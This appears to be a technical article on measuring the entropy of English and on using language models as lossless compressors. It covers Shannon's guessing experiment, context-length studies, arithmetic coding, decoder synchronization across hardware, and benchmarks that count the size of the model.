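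*Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* (Haddadi and Teahan, 2026) reports datasets that a language model predicted better but compressed worse. This can happen when a tokenizer cuts a text into many short tokens, as it may with a language that was rare in its training data. Each token is then easy to predict, but there are so many that the total loss is high.

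### Guessing the next letter

People tried to measure the entropy of English long before language models existed. Tables of letter frequencies gave 4.14 bits per letter with no context, 3.56 given the previous letter and about 3.3 given the previous two, but there were no tables for longer blocks. In 1951, Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* used a person's guesses instead. The person saw the text so far and guessed the next character, a letter or a space, until the guess was right, and the experimenter recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times and the second 8 times.

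The guess numbers contain the same information as the text, because someone who guessed in exactly the same way could use them to recover it. The entropy of the text therefore can't exceed the entropy of the guess numbers.

The guess frequencies also give a lower bound on the entropy, because texts with different entropies can produce the same frequencies. Suppose that the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess the other 20%. If every character has two possible values with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits per character. The guess frequencies would be the same if 60% of the characters were certain and the other 40% were even choices between two letters, but the entropy would be only 0.4 bits per character. Shannon proved that, for given guess frequencies, the entropy is lowest when the letters that remain possible at each position are equally likely.

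Shannon took the test passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the guesser knew 100 characters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the bounds on the entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Each figure comes from only 100 characters and is noisy. For example, the upper bound rises from 1.8 bits with 7 known characters to 2.3 bits with 11, although more context can't raise the entropy. Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, and used rough calculations to argue that it holds for people.

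Brown and colleagues used a language model instead of a person, so they could test far more text. Their model predicted each token from the previous two, using counts from 583 million tokens of news, court depositions, novels and other sources. They tested it on the Brown Corpus (named after Brown University), which contains 5.96 million characters of printed American English. The average log-loss was 1.75 bits per character, while the Unix program compress needed 4.43. Their figure is higher than Shannon's upper bound, probably because people predict English better than such a simple model. The task was also harder, since the model had to predict 95 characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation.

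### Why a model's score is an upper bound

A language model's expected log-loss can't be below the entropy of the source it predicts, but its measured log-loss can be if the test text happens to be easier to predict than usual. A long and varied test text makes this unlikely. English isn't a single source, though, so a figure for news articles doesn't limit the entropy of poems.

The model must also not have trained on the test text. Brown and colleagues point out that even subtle leaks matter, since limiting the alphabet to the characters that appear in the test text would have lowered their figure but made it invalid as a bound. It is hard to guarantee today that a model hasn't seen the test text, because developers train on much of the public web, including Wikipedia, the standard test text for compressors.

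### Long contexts

Scheibner and colleagues measured how log-loss falls as the context grows. They used 30,000 passages of web text, each 4,096 tokens long, and three public models: OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B. They also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters that can use only 2,048 tokens of context.

With 100 characters of context, the losses are within Shannon's bounds. They keep falling up to the longest contexts, about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, though Shannon had thought the entropy leveled off around 100 characters. Three of the four models agree almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Loss on Wikipedia articles also keeps falling, but loss on poems is higher and seems to reach a floor. About half of the decline in the models' uncertainty comes from a growing share of tokens they can predict with near certainty.

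Scheibner and colleagues conclude that characters thousands of positions apart depend on each other directly, but the falling loss alone doesn't prove this. The expected loss of Laplace's rule on independent tosses of a biased coin also keeps falling, as more tosses reveal the bias. Likewise, a language model might need thousands of characters to work out the topic and style of a text. Scheibner and colleagues discuss an explanation of this type, and calculate that it would require the entropy of the words given the topic to be very small, less than half a bit per character.

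They also looked for long-range correlations without a language model, by counting pairs of characters at each distance. In the web text, characters thousands of positions apart still carry a little information about each other, and this information falls slowly, roughly in proportion to $d^{-0.12}$ at distance $d$. A shared topic could also cause such correlations, so this result doesn't settle the question.

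If the loss of an ideal predictor fell to zero as the context grew, the entropy rate of English would be zero. After reanalyzing Shannon's data, Wolfgang Hilberg suggested that the entropy does fall to zero, in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. Scheibner and colleagues measured a much slower decline, and measurements at finite context lengths can't determine where it ends.

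We can check these figures against the entropy of the models' own forecasts, which closely matches the actual loss at long contexts for three of the four models. Qwen3 was overconfident, because its forecasts imply a lower loss than it actually had. Scheibner and colleagues say that the differences between types of text may come from the models' training data instead of the texts themselves. They note that dated news articles can avoid this problem, because we can choose ones published after a model finished training.

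### From log-loss to file size

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues tested language models as compressors by combining each model with arithmetic coding. Their main text file was enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, which they cut into chunks of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla 70B compressed it to 8.3% of its original size, or 0.66 bits per byte. Gzip compressed it to 32.3%, and LZMA2, the method in the 7-Zip program, to 23.0%.

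The log-loss of the text determines nearly all of the compressed size. Arithmetic coding adds fewer than 2 bits to each chunk, and enwik9 has 488,282 chunks, so this adds at most about 122,000 bytes, or 0.15% of Chinchilla's 83 MB compressed size. The coder must also round the model's probabilities without rounding any of them to zero. The 1987 program of Witten and colleagues capped the total of its symbol counts at 16,383, which is too low to give each of 128,256 tokens a nonzero count. With 32-bit precision, reserving one part in $2^{32}$ of the interval for each of those tokens uses 0.003% of the interval and adds about 0.00004 bits per token.

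Because the overhead is so small, researchers often report file sizes without making any files. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) calculates compression rates directly from the model's loss. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it can't reveal problems that appear only when another machine decodes the file.

In the experiment of Delétang and colleagues, Chinchilla 70B compressed speech recordings to 21.0% of their size (16.4% in the abstract), although it had trained mainly on text. FLAC, a specialized audio compressor, reached 30.3%. But according to Long and colleagues, that test used 8-bit audio, which has lower quality than people normally store. On 16-bit recordings from the same collection, the text model Llama 2 reached 61%, FLAC 57%, and a model that Long and colleagues trained on audio 47%. On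 24-bit music, FLAC reached 61% and a model of that kind 68%, possibly because the lowest bits of each sample are mostly noise that no model can predict.

### Short contexts and unfamiliar text

Cutting a file into chunks adds much more to its compressed size than rounding does. The model starts each chunk without context, so its first predictions are poor. Longer chunks would help, but the computing time of these models grows with the square of the context length.

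Short chunks hurt ordinary compressors even more, because these save space by finding repeated strings. In 2,048-byte chunks, gzip's result on enwik9 worsens from 32.3% to 48.1%, and LZMA2's from 23.0% to 50.0%. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same chunk length and compared 10.05% for Llama 3.2-1B with 48.07% for gzip. But gzip doesn't need such short chunks, so 32.3% is the fairer comparison. The language model still compresses much better than gzip if we ignore the model's size.

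A second difficulty is text that differs from the training data. Zhang and colleagues address it by combining the language model with Laplace's rule applied to tokens. They raise the rule's probability to the power $\alpha$ and the language model's to the power $1-\alpha$, multiply the two, and rescale the products to sum to one. They fit $\alpha$ to one sample of the text.

This helps most when the language model is weak. A Transformer with 200,000 parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Python code to 65.7% of its original size, and adding Laplace's rule reduced this to 53.9%. For Llama 3.2-1B on mathematics problems, the figure fell only from 8.54% to 8.48%. Zhang and colleagues proved that with the best $\alpha$, the expected loss of the combination is never higher than that of the better predictor alone. However, the sender has to look at the text to find the best $\alpha$,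 and must include the chosen value in the file.

### When the two machines disagree

Shannon noted that a second person could decode the guess numbers only if the two people were "mathematically, not just biologically identical". In a compressor built on a language model, the encoder and decoder must likewise compute identical probabilities, which is hard to achieve. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. A small difference in a probability moves the split points in the arithmetic coder. If the decoder then picks a wrong token, all its later predictions are based on the wrong text.

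In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) compressed files with Llama 3.1 on one Apple laptop and tried to decode them on another with a different chip. The files were 100 Wikipedia articles and the beginning of Jane Austen's *Emma*, in 50 files of 5 KB. With ordinary arithmetic coding, no file decoded correctly. An article about *Crush*, a 2009 Russian romance film, turned into a text about crushers and grinding mills.

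Their remedy, PMATIC, makes both machines round their probabilities to the same value. It first replaces each token with a fixed string of bits, 17 for Llama 3.1, and then encodes the bits one at a time, so each forecast is a single probability. Let δ be the largest difference between the machines' probabilities that the method has to tolerate. Each bit then takes these steps:

1. Both machines divide the range from 0 to 1 into the same equal bins.
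2. If the encoder's probability is more than δ from the nearest boundary between bins, the encoder sends a helper bit of 0, and both machines use the midpoint of the bin.
3. If the probability is within δ of a boundary, the encoder sends a helper bit of 1, and both machines use the boundary itself.

With four bins and δ = 0.01, if the encoder's probability is 0.482, the decoder's must be between 0.472 and 0.492, so both machines are in the bin from 0.25 to 0.5 and use 0.375. If the encoder has 0.507, the decoder might have 0.498, which is in a different bin, but the helper bit makes it use 0.5. The helper bits always have the same fixed probability, so both machines use the same value for them.

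With δ = 0.001 the laptops still couldn't exchange any files. With δ = 0.01 every file decoded correctly, but the protection increased the compressed size of *Emma* from 6.1% to 21.1% of the original. That was still smaller than the 38.0% achieved by cmix, one of the strongest ordinary compressors, though short files like these put ordinary compressors at a disadvantage.

Some of the added size is avoidable. The helper bits take up about a third of the compressed data at this setting. The coder assumes that 8% of them are ones, but the actual share was 1.1%. If it assumed 1.1%, each helper bit would take 0.09 bits instead of 0.16.

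PMATIC guarantees correct decoding only if the difference never exceeds δ, and Adler and Tang saw signs that the laptops sometimes differed by more. Another solution is to use slower software that produces identical results on every run.

### Counting the model

The receiver of a compressed file also needs the program that decodes it. An ordinary compressor takes up a few kilobytes or megabytes, but Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, since Delétang and colleagues count 2 bytes for each of its 70 billion parameters. The table shows how the ranking on enwik9 changes when they add the model's size to the compressed size. The figures for gzip and LZMA2 are for the whole file, and the others are for 2,048-byte chunks.

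| Compressor | Compressed text (% of original) | Text and model (% of original) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |

Chinchilla saves about 147 MB per gigabyte of text compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress about 950 GB of similar text before the savings equaled the model's own size. The first column of figures applies to someone who already has the model for other purposes, since the model then takes no extra space.

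The best model size depends on the amount of text. Each extra parameter takes up 2 bytes, so it reduces the total size of the model and compressed text only if it shortens the compressed text by more than that. Delétang and colleagues found that for each amount of text, this total first falls and then rises as the model grows.

Counting the model's size also removes the problem of test text in the training data. The 3.2-million-parameter Transformer was trained on the first tenth of enwik9, so its log-loss isn't a valid bound on the entropy of English. But any text it memorized is stored in its parameters, whose size is included in the total. The 17.7% is therefore a fair compression result, except that it leaves out the small program that runs the model.

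Some recent compressors use much smaller models. Tacconelli (2026) describes Nacrith, which reduces enwik8, the first 100 MB of enwik9, to 11.7 MB, or 0.94 bits per byte. The receiver also needs about 500 MB of weights, five times the size of the original text. Tsai (2026) used an existing language model without further training and compressed enwik9 to about 18% of its original size, counting the model. This is close to the result for the Transformer in the table, whose training data included part of the file.

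A compressor can also avoid sending any weights by training its model on the text as it goes. *StateSMix* (Tacconelli, 2026) does this with a small neural network. The encoder and decoder start from the same initial values and make the same adjustments after every 32 tokens, so the file is complete without a separate model. However, the network has to learn English from scratch, so the early text takes more bits to encode. On enwik8, StateSMix uses 2.130 bits per byte, compared with 1.989 for xz, an ordinary compressor that uses the same method as 7-Zip.

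Two long-running benchmarks measure the size of everything the receiver needs. The Large Text Compression Benchmark ranks programs by the compressed size of enwik9 plus the size of an archive with the decompressor and any files it requires. Matt Mahoney, who runs it, explains that compressing text requires a model that can tell a likely phrase, such as "recognize speech", from an unlikely one that sounds similar, such as "reckon eyes peach". The second, the Hutter Prize, is funded by Marcus Hutter. It uses the same file and limits decompression to less than 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours.

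In April 2026, the record on the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page was 110,793,128 bytes, including the decompressor. That is 11.1% of the original, or 0.89 bits per byte, well below the best totals for language models above. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll wrote the program, *fx2-cmix*, and submitted it in September 2024. Like other programs in the cmix family, it combines the predictions of many small models that learn from the file during compression. It also transforms the text and reorders the Wikipedia articles before compressing them. Other programs that exceed the prize's limits on time and memory have reached about 107 million bytes.

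Competitors under these rules keep their neural networks tiny. *cmix-obias*, a later Hutter Prize submission that builds on fx2-cmix, includes a pretrained network whose weights take up only 23,002 bytes. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) limits the whole decompressor to 1 MB, less than a sixth of the space that the weights of the 3.2-million-parameter Transformer would need.
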